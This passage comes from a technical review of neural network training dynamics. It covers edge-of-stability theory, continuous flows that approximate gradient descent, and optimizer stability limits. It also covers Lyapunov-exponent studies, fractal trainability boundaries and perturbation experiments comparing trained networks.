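s → s + η(a − x²/2)

While x is small, s rises by about ηa per step, which is progressive sharpening. Once s exceeds 2/η, x changes sign at every step and grows in magnitude. When x² exceeds 2a, s begins to fall, because the weights are now high on the valley walls, where the loss is lower if the valley is wider. Eventually s drops below 2/η, the oscillation shrinks, and s can rise again.

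*Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) showed that the same mechanism operates in general losses. Suppose the weights have moved a distance x along the sharpest direction, u. In the quadratic approximation, the gradient lies along u. The next term in the gradient's expansion is ½x²∇³L(u, u), where ∇³L is the third derivative of the loss. Since ∇³L(u, u) equals ∇S, the gradient of the sharpness, subtracting this term at each step of gradient descent moves the weights towards lower sharpness. The term depends on x², so its sign stays the same as the weights oscillate along u, and its effect accumulates.

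Writing y for the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η, they obtain a reduced model with two variables:

xₜ₊₁ ≈ −(1 + ηyₜ)xₜ

yₜ₊₁ ≈ yₜ + η(α − βxₜ²/2)

The coefficient α = −∇L·∇S measures how fast ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and β = ‖∇S‖² measures how strongly the oscillation lowers it. In the valley, α = a and β = 1. Movement in all other directions continues as usual, so the loss keeps falling over the long run. The path stays close to the one descent would take if confined to regions with sharpness at most 2/η.

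### Cycling or settling

The reduced model has a fixed point at which the sharpness is exactly 2/η (y = 0) and the oscillation has a constant size, |x| = √(2α/β). Whether trajectories approach this point is a separate question. If α and β are constant and |x| and y change slowly enough to treat time as continuous, they don't. Damian and colleagues show that the equations are then equivalent to the classic predator–prey model, with the oscillation as the predator and the sharpness as its prey. The quantity

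z − ln z − 1 + y²/α, where z = βx²/(2α),

never changes, so each trajectory goes round the fixed point in a closed loop. If the oscillation starts at 1% of its equilibrium size, for example, it grows to 3.4 times that size, collapses back to 1% and repeats the cycle forever.

In discrete steps, the reduced model's fixed point is slightly unstable. Linearizing around it gives the multipliers 1 ± iη√(2α), whose magnitude is just above 1, so trajectories spiral slowly outwards. If η√α is 0.01, a cycle takes about 444 steps, and a small cycle widens by about 4.5% each time. Taken literally, the model explains why the sharpness keeps returning to 2/η but predicts that it will never settle there.

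Yet in real networks it did settle. Damian and colleagues trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a two-layer Transformer on film-review sentences labelled by sentiment. After a few cycles, the sharpness and the oscillation converged to the predicted fixed point. The difference comes from the coefficients. The reduced model assumes that a push towards lower sharpness lasts forever, but in a network the curvature in other directions gradually undoes such pushes. If a fraction c of y fades at each step, the second equation becomes

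yₜ₊₁ = (1 − c)yₜ + η(α − βxₜ²/2)

and the fixed point attracts nearby trajectories whenever c is greater than 2η²α. In the example above, this requires a fading of only 0.02% per step. Their full equations contain fading of this kind, with a strength that varies during training.

The evidence for settling is experimental. Damian and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the full equations track gradient descent for a number of steps proportional to 1/(η√α). The length of a single cycle scales the same way, so the theorem can't show what happens over many cycles. It also assumes only one direction is unstable. In practice, further directions reach the limit one after another, and Damian and colleagues found the dynamics considerably more erratic once several had done so.

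### Runs that never settle

Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, takes a different approach, with an identity that holds for every run of full-batch gradient descent on a smooth loss. Let dₖ be the k-th step and rₖ a weighted average of the curvature along that step. Then

Σ ‖dₖ‖²(2/η − rₖ) = 2(L₀ − L_K)

where L₀ and L_K are the losses at the start and after K steps. In the one-weight example with loss 5w², a run from w = 1 at a learning rate of 0.15 takes steps whose squares add up to 3. The curvature is 10, which is 3.33 below the limit. The product is 10, twice the initial loss of 5.

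Because the loss can only fall by a finite amount, the average curvature along a run's steps must approach 2/η if the loss stays bounded and the run keeps moving, meaning that its squared steps add up to infinity. This average gives larger steps more weight. In Litman's experiments on a three-layer network, it approached 2/η at all four learning rates tested. Litman calls the threshold a global attractor, but the identity does not support so strong a claim. The one-weight run satisfies the identity and converges at a curvature of 10, well below its limit of 13.3. The identity forces the average toward 2/η only in runs that keep moving, and it does not explain why the sharpness rises in networks before they have converged.

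Training cannot settle if no solution is flat enough for the learning rate. In the network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, the flattest solutions, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), have a sharpness of 2. Unstable runs can reach a flat enough solution at learning rates up to 1. Above 1 none exists, so self-stabilization cannot bring the weights to a stable solution, and the oscillation becomes permanent. Litman proves that in sufficiently wide two-layer linear networks, a cycle of two points appears at this threshold, and that its size grows with the square root of the amount by which the learning rate exceeds the threshold.

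Near that threshold, the two weights become equal and follow the double-well map. In the map's two-point cycle at a learning rate of 1.1, the sharpness is well above 2/η at one point and well below it at the other, but the average curvature along the line between them is exactly 2/η. At higher learning rates, the weights and the sharpness both go through period doublings and then become chaotic.

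It is less clear how closely this toy resembles a real network. When the toy converges from an unstable start, its sharpness can end far below the limit. In the earlier example at a learning rate of 0.5, it ended near 2 when the limit was 4. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, point out that such gaps are common in matrix factorization and two-layer networks, whereas deep networks finish just below 2/η. They constructed a simple function on which training also ends just below 2/η, proved why this happens in a large region, and observed branching behaviour that researchers have also seen in neural networks. This supports the idea that cycles and period doubling occur beyond the cubic map, but a branching pattern in the sharpness doesn't by itself establish chaos in the weights. Establishing chaos requires measuring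 how fast neighbouring runs separate.

### Equations for the average path

The rapid oscillation makes gradient flow a poor description of training at the edge, since gradient flow has no learning rate and continues into ever sharper regions. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, instead derive an equation for the path averaged over the oscillation. With one unstable direction, it is

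dw̄/dt = −η∇L(w̄) − (η/2)v∇S(w̄)

where w̄ is the averaged position and v is the mean square size of the oscillation. Below the limit, v is zero and the equation reduces to gradient flow. At the limit, v takes the value that just stops the sharpness from rising, which is 2α/β, the fixed point of the reduced model.

The loss along this central flow falls steadily. The loss recorded during training is higher by about v/η because the weights are on the walls of the valley, not at its floor. A rise in the recorded loss can therefore mean that the oscillation has grown while the underlying path is still making progress. Their derivation is informal, so the argument for the flow rests on its numerical accuracy, which they report to be high across a range of architectures. In one example, they trained a small Vision Transformer on part of CIFAR-10 at a learning rate of 0.01. Its sharpness reached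 200 after about 2,900 steps and stayed near that value while the loss fell unevenly.

When several directions are unstable, central flow has to solve a constrained matrix problem at every moment. *Rod Flow* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) avoids this by treating two consecutive weight settings as the ends of a rod. It tracks the rod's midpoint and extent, and evaluates the gradient at both ends. The starting equations for the midpoint and extent are exact, and the only approximation is replacing discrete steps with continuous time. If the rod is short, a local version of the central-flow equation follows from the rod equations.

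Regis and Chewi compared the two flows on a three-layer fully connected network, a three-layer convolutional network and a two-layer Transformer. Both flows stayed orders of magnitude closer to gradient descent than gradient flow did. Rod Flow was more accurate than central flow on the convolutional network and less accurate on the other two. They started all the flows only after gradient descent had passed the turbulent period that begins when the sharpness first reaches the limit, so the comparison covers only the calmer regime afterward.

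Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, addresses the turbulent period. Edge Flow tracks the centre, the direction and the size of the oscillation, and gives the size its own equation:

dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x

The oscillation grows while the sharpness S is above the limit and shrinks while S is below it, so the size of the oscillation lags behind the sharpness. Central flow adjusts the size instantly, so it holds the sharpness at the limit as soon as S reaches it. When a convolutional network was trained on 1,000 images with gradient descent, the sharpness overshot the limit and then oscillated around it with shrinking swings. Edge Flow reproduced this pattern, although the timing of its swings differed somewhat when Marion simulated the flow in fine steps.

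The lag also suggests a cause for the loss spikes at the onset, and two ways to reduce them. One is to start from a slightly larger oscillation, so that the correction begins sooner. The other is to simulate the movement of the centre in smaller steps. Both worked in a small network trained on 400 images, but Marion tested them in a numerical simulation of Edge Flow, which is itself a modified training algorithm. Marion also suggests that adding a little noise along the sharpest direction could prevent spikes in large-scale training, but this has not been tested.

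All three flows need gradients of the real loss at every point on their path, so using them to predict where a run will end in effect requires carrying out the run. Even at its coarsest setting, Edge Flow takes about three times as much computation as gradient descent. The flows' accuracy is evidence that the oscillation and its effect on sharpness account for most of the difference between gradient descent and gradient flow.

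### Momentum and Adam

Each optimizer has its own sharpness limit. When Cohen and colleagues trained networks with the two standard kinds of momentum, Polyak and Nesterov, the sharpness rose to the limit for the method in use and levelled off there.

| Method, with β = 0.9 where it applies | Limit on sharpness | Limit at η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 2/η | 200 |
| Nesterov momentum | 1.36/η | 136 |
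| Polyak momentum, summing past gradients | 3.8/η | 380 |
| Polyak momentum, averaging past gradients | 38/η | 3,800 |

The last two rows describe the same method under different conventions. Summing gives the past gradients weights of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, which add up to 10. Averaging divides these weights by 10, so each step is a tenth of the size and the limit is ten times as high.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, tested how much the choice of optimizer matters before a run reaches its stability limit. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with ten optimizers, including plain stochastic gradient descent and several forms of momentum, for 200,000 steps at each of a wide range of learning rates. After they corrected the learning rate for the total weight each optimizer gives to past gradients, the ten sets of sharpness and loss curves almost coincided until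 near the edge, where each optimizer's own limit took effect. The path up to the limit thus depends mainly on the network and the data, while the optimizer determines where sharpness stops rising.

Lee and Lee also found that sharpening doesn't always occur. If the sharpness starts above the limit, it has to fall. It also ended below its starting value at very low learning rates, but that may be mainly because the runs were too short. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, 200,000 steps of plain gradient descent amount to the same training time as two steps at 0.01. These runs probably ended during the brief early dip that Cohen and colleagues had already seen, before sharpening begins.

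Adam averages past gradients, usually with β₁ = 0.9, so its stability limit is 38/η, where η is the learning rate. This limit applies to the preconditioned sharpness, which is the curvature after Adam divides by √ν, the square root of its running average of squared gradients. If η is 0.001 and √ν is 0.0001 for every weight, the limit is 38,000 for preconditioned sharpness and 3.8 for ordinary sharpness. If the gradients become ten times larger and stay that way, √ν also becomes ten times larger, and the limit on ordinary sharpness rises to 38.

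An unstable Adam run can therefore recover in two ways, by moving to a flatter region or by increasing ν until its steps are small enough. The ordinary sharpness has no fixed ceiling, so measuring it alone does not show whether Adam is at its edge of stability. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022) established that Adam's oscillations can be understood as an adaptive version of this regime. The central-flow analysis of RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, finds both kinds of recovery. The optimizer adjusts its steps to the local curvature, and its oscillations also move it towards regions where it can take larger steps.

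### Mini-batches

When Cohen and colleagues trained networks with stochastic gradient descent, the sharpness did not always settle at a fixed value, but larger learning rates and smaller batches led to lower sharpness.

Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explain the lower sharpness by adding random noise to the reduced model:

xₜ₊₁ = −(1 + ηyₜ)xₜ − ηζₜ

where ζ is the noise in the gradient along the sharpest direction, with variance σ². For the sharpness to stop rising, the mean square of x must still be 2α/β. The noise now supplies part of this oscillation, so the sharpness must be low enough for the rest to shrink at each step. Balancing the two effects puts the average sharpness below 2/η by

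ΔS = ηβσ²/(4α)

The variance σ² is inversely proportional to the batch size. If the limit is 200 and batches of 256 hold the sharpness at 190, batches of 64 should hold it at about 160, provided α and β stay the same. Liao and colleagues report quantitative agreement between predicted and measured gaps in three kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10.

The formula divides by α, so the predicted gap grows without limit as progressive sharpening weakens. In that limit there is no equilibrium, and the noise keeps pushing the sharpness down. The reduced model also treats the variance of the noise as independent of how far the weights have swung. At a solution that fits every example exactly, this noise vanishes and the predicted gap closes. Mulayoff and Michaeli's exact threshold stays below 2/η even at such a solution if the curvature varies between examples. Gradient noise and varying curvature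 are therefore separate reasons why stochastic training stays in flatter regions.

Batch sharpness, a different measure of curvature, may have a simpler limit. It is the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient, averaged over batches. Liao and colleagues cite work by Andreyev and Beneventano, who found that batch sharpness levels off at 2/η during stochastic training and call this regime the edge of stochastic stability. With full batches, batch sharpness reduces to the curvature along the gradient. At the edge of stability, that gradient lies mostly in the sharpest direction, so the ordinary version of the rule is roughly a special case.

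### How far the measurements reach

The models closest to language models in these experiments are a few small Transformers, and the ones trained on WikiText-2 and on film reviews used full batches. Large language models have billions of weights and train with Adam, random batches and a changing learning rate. None of the experiments combines these conditions or follows a model from pretraining into fine-tuning. The mechanism doesn't depend on size, but measurements are needed to tell whether a large model spends much of its training at the edge. Progressive sharpening is weaker in wider networks, and a short fine-tuning run at a low learning rate may end before the sharpness gets near the limit.

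As the learning rate falls towards the end of pretraining, the limit on sharpness rises, and the experiment with the reduced learning rate suggests that a model with enough steps left can move into sharper regions. A higher learning rate at the start of fine-tuning would then be more likely to destabilize the model, as in the two-weight network, and a burst of oscillation could carry it to a flatter region. However, the fine-tuning loss has its own curvature, so the sharpness at the end of pretraining is only a rough guide to whether this would happen.

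At the edge of stability, trajectories are attracted to a sharpness of 2/η. Fixing the sharpness at this value places one condition on the weights. In the iris network, which has 83 weights and biases, this typically leaves an 82-dimensional surface, and in a large model it leaves billions of dimensions. The weights keep moving along this surface, and the falling loss is a sign that the network's behaviour is still changing.

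The attraction also operates only during training, and the current learning rate sets the value towards which the sharpness moves. After the learning rate fell from 2/200 to 2/300, nothing held the sharpness at its old level. If a perturbation raises a network's sharpness during training, self-stabilization lowers it again without necessarily reversing the perturbation, because the network can move to any sufficiently flat region nearby. The same applies when the training data changes. A language model trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them could both train at a sharpness of 2/η, so a return to that value after fine-tuning would not show which behaviour the model had kept.

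## Lyapunov exponents computed for networks in training

Sharpness describes a single step in one direction, whereas a Lyapunov exponent can cover a whole training run. Several groups have computed exponents for small networks, and their measurements are fairly consistent. It is less clear that a positive exponent means training is chaotic.

### Two ways to compute an exponent

One method computes the Hessian H at every step and multiplies the matrices I − ηH along the run. If Y is the product after t steps, the exponents are the eigenvalues of

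(1/2t) ln(YᵀY)

A network with N weights has N Lyapunov exponents. The largest is the growth rate of the fastest-growing displacement, and the others are growth rates in further directions perpendicular to it. Computing them is difficult for large networks because the Hessian has N² entries. At each step, it has 6,889 entries for the iris network, which has 83 weights, and about 2.6 billion for a network with 50,890 weights.

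Benettin's algorithm avoids most of this computation when only the largest exponent is needed. It follows a single displacement, records the factor by which each step changes its length, rescales it to length 1 and averages the logarithms of the factors. If three steps give factors of 2, 0.5 and 3, the exponent is (ln 2 + ln 0.5 + ln 3)/3 ≈ 0.37 per step. Each step requires only the product of the Hessian with one vector, which a program can compute without writing out the Hessian.

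The other method needs no curvature, only the growing distance between perturbed copies of a network:

Λ = (1/τ) ln(d(τ)/d(0))

Here d is the average distance between the original and its copies, and τ is the time at which exponential growth stops. Researchers must choose τ by eye or by searching for the window with the best exponential fit. The perturbation must be small enough for the linear approximation to hold but large enough to survive rounding. In single-precision arithmetic, neighbouring numbers near 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart, so rounding would erase a perturbation of 10⁻⁸ to such a weight.

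A random perturbation can also miss the fastest growth. In a network with a billion weights, the perturbation's component along any given direction is typically about 1/32,000 of its total length. If only that direction expands, by 10% per step, the component takes about 109 steps to reach the perturbation's original length. Short tests on large models therefore measure typical growth, which can be far below the maximum.

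### Learning without the expanding directions

Herrmann and colleagues used the matrix method on a network with one hidden layer of 20 units and on a small convolutional network. Both classified 16-by-16-pixel images of handwritten digits or clothing. The networks were small enough for them to compute the full Hessian at every step.

A training step expands displacements along directions where the curvature is negative or above 2/η. For most of training, almost no curvatures exceeded 2/η, so these runs stayed below the edge of stability. Nearly all the expanding directions had negative curvature, and their number fell as training went on.

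To test whether learning depends on the expanding directions, they removed the part of the gradient along those directions at each step and applied the rest. The networks stopped improving at much lower accuracy than under ordinary training. Removing only the negative-curvature directions had the same effect, whereas removing all the positive-curvature directions did little harm. In other runs the removal began only after 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 steps, and learning slowed from that point on.

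This is surprising, because the gradient overlaps more with directions of positive curvature. Herrmann and colleagues explain that the descent gets steeper as the network moves along a direction of negative curvature, so large improvements can come later, while a direction of positive curvature leads to a nearby minimum, where little remains to be gained.

They conclude that training can work well only if its dynamics are locally chaotic, but the experiment supports a narrower claim. On a ridge, neighbouring runs separate along the same direction that leads off the ridge, so the modified rule blocks both effects. The networks may have failed because they could no longer leave the ridge. In that case, the separation of neighbouring runs is a side effect of learning and does not contribute to it.

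### Exponents that fall towards zero

Over longer windows, Herrmann and colleagues found that the largest exponents started above zero and approached zero as training progressed. Part of this decline comes from dividing the accumulated growth by more steps. If a displacement grows a thousandfold in the first 1,000 steps and then stays the same size, its exponent is 0.0069 per step after 1,000 steps and 0.00069 after 10,000. Neutral directions would also produce exponents near zero. Such an exponent is compatible with a separation that has stopped growing or one that is still growing, but more slowly than exponentially.

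The distances themselves show which of these happened. Herrmann and colleagues perturbed the starting weights by a length of 0.1 in five ways, including along the fastest-growing direction, along the fastest-shrinking one and at random. In every case the copies kept moving apart after their training accuracy had stopped improving. The distance followed approximately

d(t) ≈ √(αt² + βt)

The two terms come from a simple model in which the gradients of two copies differ by a constant plus random noise. The noise makes the copies drift apart like two random walkers, so the distance between them grows as √t. The constant difference accumulates in one direction and adds a distance proportional to t, which dominates once t exceeds β/α.

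In the main experiments the distance reached about 1, compared with an expected 6.4 between two independently initialized networks. A curve with two adjustable constants can fit many smoothly rising distances, so the fit supports this explanation only weakly. The runs were too short to show whether the distance eventually levels off, as it must if the copies end up in a low-loss region of limited size. The copies also did not always separate in the order expected from the exponents.

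Danovski and colleagues saw copies of the iris network separate slowly in training that used no random batches. At a learning rate of 0.01, the distance between copies rose and fell irregularly, then grew slowly, for perturbations of every size from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻². Non-exponential separation also occurs in perturbation experiments on larger networks.

Their first explanation was a random walk along neutral directions. In that case, some weights should travel a long way and end up close to where they started, but they found no such weights. They now favour an explanation based on cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as a network becomes more confident, even after it classifies every example correctly. The weights therefore keep moving outwards, and copies of the network that move in slightly different directions steadily grow apart. This would be a natural source of the constant difference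 in Herrmann and colleagues' model.

Perturbations late in training had a different effect. Danovski and colleagues perturbed the iris network after 4,000 epochs and resumed training on the same data. In many cases the distance dropped sharply at first and then hardly changed, so the network returned only part of the way. In a few cases the distance grew. The partial return is consistent with a solution that has a few steep directions, along which training undoes the perturbation, and many flat ones, along which the perturbation remains.

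### Exponential separation at large learning rates

When Danovski and colleagues raised the learning rate on the iris task from 0.01 to 1, many slightly perturbed copies of the network separated exponentially within the first 200 steps. The mean exponent was 0.33 per step across 500 starting points with five copies each. It hardly changed with smaller perturbations, as expected of a genuine growth rate. However, they kept only good exponential fits with an exponent above 0.05, which discarded about 10% of the starts and guaranteed a positive mean. If the discarded starts had an exponent of zero, the overall mean would be about 0.30, so the filter has little effect on the mean here, but it would have a large effect at learning rates where few starts pass.

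At a learning rate of 5, the iris network learned almost nothing. Its loss switched between cycling through three narrow ranges and looking random. In the run examined, a few weights accounted for this switching, while the rest stayed constant. An estimate based on the loss alone found exponential separation from some points in the series and none from others, a difference that a single number can hide.

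Jiménez-González and colleagues extended the method to a network with 64 hidden units and 50,890 weights that classifies the 60,000 handwritten digits of the MNIST training set. They perturbed every weight by at most 10⁻⁸. At a learning rate of 10, the exponent averaged about 0.68 per epoch over 50 starting points. Each epoch is a single step because they used full batches, so a difference almost doubles at each step and grows about 700-million-fold in 30 steps. This growth would bring a difference of 10⁻⁸ up to the size of the weights, which is consistent with the levelling-off after about 30 epochs.

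The average exponent turned positive between learning rates of 1 and 10. At a learning rate of about 7.5, nearly every starting point showed exponential separation, and training took the fewest epochs to reach 90% test accuracy. The same coincidence occurred with other activation functions, with a second hidden layer, with weight decay, in a small convolutional network and on the iris and CIFAR-10 tasks. The accuracy target on CIFAR-10 was only 30%, because such simple networks do poorly on it.

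Jiménez-González and colleagues infer that chaos speeds up learning by making the network explore more of the weight space before it settles. A simpler possible explanation is that larger steps save time until they overshoot too much, so the best learning rate lies near the onset of instability even without chaos. For example, gradient descent is never chaotic on a quadratic loss with curvatures of 10 and 1, yet it converges fastest at a learning rate of 2/(10 + 1) ≈ 0.18, just below the 0.2 above which it diverges. Testing whether exploration itself helps would require changing the sensitivity of the run while keeping the size of its steps the same.

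A follow-up study, *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa, 2026), reduced each run of the same network to one number per epoch. The method computes the distance between every pair of snapshots from a run, then places the snapshots on a line so that these distances change as little as possible. Exponents computed from positions on the line depended on the learning rate in almost the same way as those computed from all 50,890 weights. A summary can therefore still reveal the instability if it preserves distances between weight settings, which the loss does not.

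For each learning rate, the researchers trained one network and 25 slightly perturbed copies. The final positions stayed within a narrow range at learning rates below about 7.5 and spread out widely above that, so the early separation had lasting effects at large learning rates. The researchers interpret the final positions at a learning rate of 10 as separate local minima, but these positions are averages over the last 50 epochs, and a steady average does not establish that the weights have stopped moving.

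### Predicting which runs will fail

Lyapunov exponents have uses besides testing for chaos. Sharafi and colleagues computed all nine exponents for each run of their nine-parameter network, together with the covariant Lyapunov vectors. The dynamics carry each of these vectors to its counterpart at the next step, so a small displacement along the third vector stays along the third vector and grows or shrinks at the third exponent's rate. Unlike the eigenvectors of a Hessian, covariant Lyapunov vectors need not be perpendicular. When two of them become nearly parallel, directions that used to behave differently have merged, which in other dynamical systems often precedes an abrupt change.

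With ReLU activation, a few runs failed, ending with a loss above 100. This happened only when the three largest exponents were positive and the rest were near zero or positive, so hardly any directions were contracting. The covariant vectors in these runs were also closer together. At the earliest of four checkpoints, the best single exponent ranked a failed run above a successful one 98.8% of the time, compared with 96.0% for the current loss and 95.2% for a classifier that combined all nine exponents. Sharafi and colleagues doubt that the small gain justifies the extra computation.

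They also report that the largest exponent over the whole of training was positive in 33% of the ReLU runs and 62% of the runs with tanh, another activation function, and they describe these runs as chaotic. The sign is a poor guide to chaos in the ReLU runs, because they modelled training as gradient flow, under which the rescaling symmetry of each hidden unit creates a quantity that never changes. With two hidden units, two of the nine exponents should therefore be zero in the long run, and finite-time estimates of a zero exponent will come out slightly positive in some runs and slightly negative in others. *Utilizing Lyapunov Exponents in designing deep neural networks*, another small study from 2024, likewise proposes exponents as a practical tool, for choosing activation functions and starting weights.

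### The boundary between success and failure

Lyapunov exponents measure sensitivity to the weights, but training can also be sensitive to its settings. In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) trained a 272-weight network with one hidden layer of 16 units on random data. He gave each of the two weight layers its own learning rate, ran up to 1,000 steps of gradient descent for each pair of learning rates on a fine grid, and coloured each point by whether training converged or diverged.

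Magnifying the boundary between the two colours revealed further islands and filaments in every region he chose, over more than ten orders of magnitude, until the image blurred at the limits of double-precision arithmetic. He tested six conditions, including a network without nonlinear activations, a dataset with a single example, and random batches. The fine structure persisted with random batches, although he had expected their randomness to remove it. In one condition, the grid varied the average starting weight instead of one of the learning rates, so the boundary is also intricate with respect to where training begins.

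Box counting measures how intricate the boundary is. If the number of squares of side s needed to cover the boundary is proportional to s⁻ᴰ, its dimension is D. A smooth curve has a dimension of 1, and a boundary that fills the plane has a dimension of 2. Sohl-Dickstein's estimates ranged from 1.17 to 1.98. Knowing the learning rates more precisely helps less when the dimension is higher. If the rates are known to within s, the share of settings too close to the boundary to tell which side they are on is proportional to s²⁻ᴰ. Making s ten times smaller reduces this share by a factor of 10 for a smooth curve, 6.8 for a dimension of 1.17, and only 1.05 for a dimension of 1.98.

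In *Mapping the Edge of Chaos*, Torkamandi (2025) repeated the experiment with a Transformer of 95,973 weights that learns to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time. Torkamandi trained it with Adam, using one learning rate for the attention layers and another for the rest. The boundary's dimension ranged from 1.54 to 1.98, depending on the region. The highest values could partly reflect noise. A run counted as converged only if its final loss met several thresholds, and if runs near those thresholds succeeded by chance, the resulting speckle would have a dimension of 2 and look alike at every magnification. Repeating runs at identical settings would separate real structure from such noise.

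Even a simple loss function can produce a fractal boundary. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) obtained one by adding a cosine ripple to a simple loss or multiplying the loss by one. The boundary became fractal once the ripple was rough enough to make the loss non-convex. Training can still be predictable in general, since a small change in the learning rate doesn't change the outcome away from the boundary. Sohl-Dickstein picked the regions by hand and points out that some parts of the boundary must be smooth. For instance, if the first layer's learning rate is tiny, training reduces to linear regression. However, he notes that the best settings are often close to the edge of instability, so a search for them tends to approach the boundary.

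### Whether to call it chaos

The textbook definition of chaos requires sensitivity to initial conditions, trajectories that mix throughout the set of possible states, and periodic cycles arbitrarily close to every state. Herrmann and colleagues quote this definition in *Chaotic Dynamics are Intrinsic to Neural Network Training with SGD*, but they use the term, including in the title, to mean only sensitivity to initial conditions, which they consider the part most relevant to optimization.

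A positive one-step exponent is weak evidence even of sensitivity, because it occurs at every saddle point. On the loss (x² − y²)/2, nearby runs separate exponentially along y, but each moves away predictably and never returns.

Averaging one-step exponents does not reliably give the long-run exponent, because the expanding direction can change between steps. Suppose that odd steps multiply displacements by 1.1 along x and 0.5 along y, and even steps do the reverse. The largest exponent of each step is 0.095, but every two steps shrink all displacements to 55% of their size, so the long-run exponent is −0.30 per step.

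The opposite problem arises in the limit of infinite time. *Scalable Nested Optimization for Deep Learning* (2024) points out that all runs in the basin of attraction of the same fixed point share one long-run exponent, because the endless steps near the fixed point outweigh everything before them. A run that converges to a stable solution therefore cannot have a positive long-run exponent, however erratic its early steps were. Lowering the learning rate to zero also pulls the average exponent towards zero. Applied strictly, the definition would class almost any successful training run as non-chaotic.

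Finite-time exponents avoid this problem but depend on choices that would not matter in the infinite limit, such as the unit used to measure the weights. If a displacement moves from the first layer to the second during 30 steps, measuring second-layer weights in units ten times smaller raises the exponent by (ln 10)/30 ≈ 0.08 per step. If it moves in a single step, the same change of units adds 2.3. The exponent also depends on the unit of time. Per step, the exponent of 0.68 on MNIST is about twice the 0.33 on the iris task. But the learning rate was 10 on MNIST and 1 on iris, so per unit of training time (steps multiplied by learning rate), the separation on MNIST was about five times slower.

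The edge of stability doesn't by itself imply chaos. If the sharpness is 2/η, the multiplier in the sharpest direction is −1, so the one-step exponent in that direction is zero. In the MNIST experiments, the exponential separation occurred in the first few dozen epochs, before the sharpness settled near 2/η.

Jiménez-González and colleagues' term "transient chaos" suits these MNIST runs best. Copies of the network separate exponentially over many steps before the distance between them levels off, which suggests that the runs stay within a bounded region for that time. This resembles the chaotic double well much more closely than a positive one-step exponent does, but showing that the resemblance is complete would still require evidence of mixing. At ordinary learning rates, the measurements support a weaker description, in which training is sensitive early on and the copies later drift apart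 slowly.

### Larger models and fine-tuning

These experiments differ greatly from language model training. The largest network Jiménez-González and colleagues measured exponents for had 789,258 weights. Both Jiménez-González and colleagues and Danovski and colleagues used full batches and constant learning rates, and found exponential separation mostly at learning rates far above the usual range. Studies using the matrix method have covered random batches, but only in much smaller networks. Chemnitz and colleagues note that the exponent in their stability theorem is very hard to use for a concrete training run beyond the neighbourhood of a solution.

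*Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) adapts the idea to language model pretraining. It treats the weights and both of Adam's running averages as one state and can perturb each of the three separately. It measures displacements with a norm that changes with the optimizer's state, so its exponents are not directly comparable with those from the small networks. Computing the largest exponent exactly is infeasible at this scale, so the paper instead measures the typical growth of random displacements over short windows.

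Farid computed Lyapunov exponents for Pythia, a family of open language models, at successive stages of pretraining. The average over depth settled early, while the values for individual layers kept changing. These exponents describe signals passing through fixed weights, not the separation of training runs.

No one appears to have published a Lyapunov exponent for the fine-tuning of a language model. It can't be safely guessed from the small-network results, because it depends on effective curvatures that differ by orders of magnitude between optimizers. With plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.00001, a displacement in a direction of curvature −1 grows by 1% in 1,000 steps. With Adam at the same learning rate, ignoring momentum and assuming that Adam divides the curvature by a typical gradient size of 0.0001, the same displacement grows by 10% in one step and more than a hundredfold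 in 50.

The method of perturbed copies would be practical here, since it needs only a few extra fine-tuning runs on the same batches. It would measure how fast the weights separate, but two models with different weights can still refuse the same requests. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) uses a criterion closer to this concern about behavior, under which training is stable if a small perturbation of the starting weights does not significantly change the trained network.

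## Perturbation experiments: when training runs part ways

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Altıntaş, Kwok, Raffel and Rolnick (2025) test stability directly. They train a network for t steps, copy it, add a small perturbation to the weights of one copy, and train both copies to the end. Both copies see the same batches in the same order, with the same random changes to the images, and the hardware computes deterministically. Without the perturbation, the two copies would finish identical, so any difference at the end comes from the perturbation.

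Perturbation sizes are relative to the network's weights at initialization, so a 1% perturbation is about a hundredth as long as the vector of those weights. Each perturbation points either in a random direction or along the gradient on a fresh batch, which imitates one extra training step.

### Ways to compare two trained networks

The simplest measure is the distance between the two sets of weights, although renumbering hidden units changes it without changing the function.

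The loss barrier measures how far the loss rises on the straight line between the networks. For trained weights θ_A and θ_B it is the largest value, over all α between 0 and 1, of

L(αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) − αL(θ_A) − (1 − α)L(θ_B)

Two networks are linearly connected if the barrier between them is close to zero, and researchers usually take this to mean that they lie in the same loss basin. However, networks that compute the same function can have a high barrier between them. For example, in the network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are equivalent solutions, but halfway between them both weights are zero and the loss is 0.5. Conversely, linearly connected networks can give different answers to the same input.

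To test whether a barrier comes from how the hidden units are numbered, Altıntaş and colleagues renumber one network's units to bring its weights as close as possible to the other's, then measure the barrier again. If the barrier falls, differences in numbering caused at least part of it. Otherwise, the networks may compute different functions, or the matching algorithm may have missed a better numbering.

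They also compare internal representations, using the outputs of each network's last block of layers on 1,000 inputs. Their measure, angular CKA, is 0 if the two networks arrange these inputs in the same way relative to one another and π/2 if the arrangements are unrelated. Renumbering the neurons does not affect it, but networks with similar representations can still lie in different basins. Also, 1,000 ordinary inputs may not reveal a difference that appears only on unusual ones. Other studies measure how often the two networks give different answers on test inputs. This disagreement rate is the closest of these measures to behaviour, but it also depends on the choice of inputs.

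### An early sensitive phase

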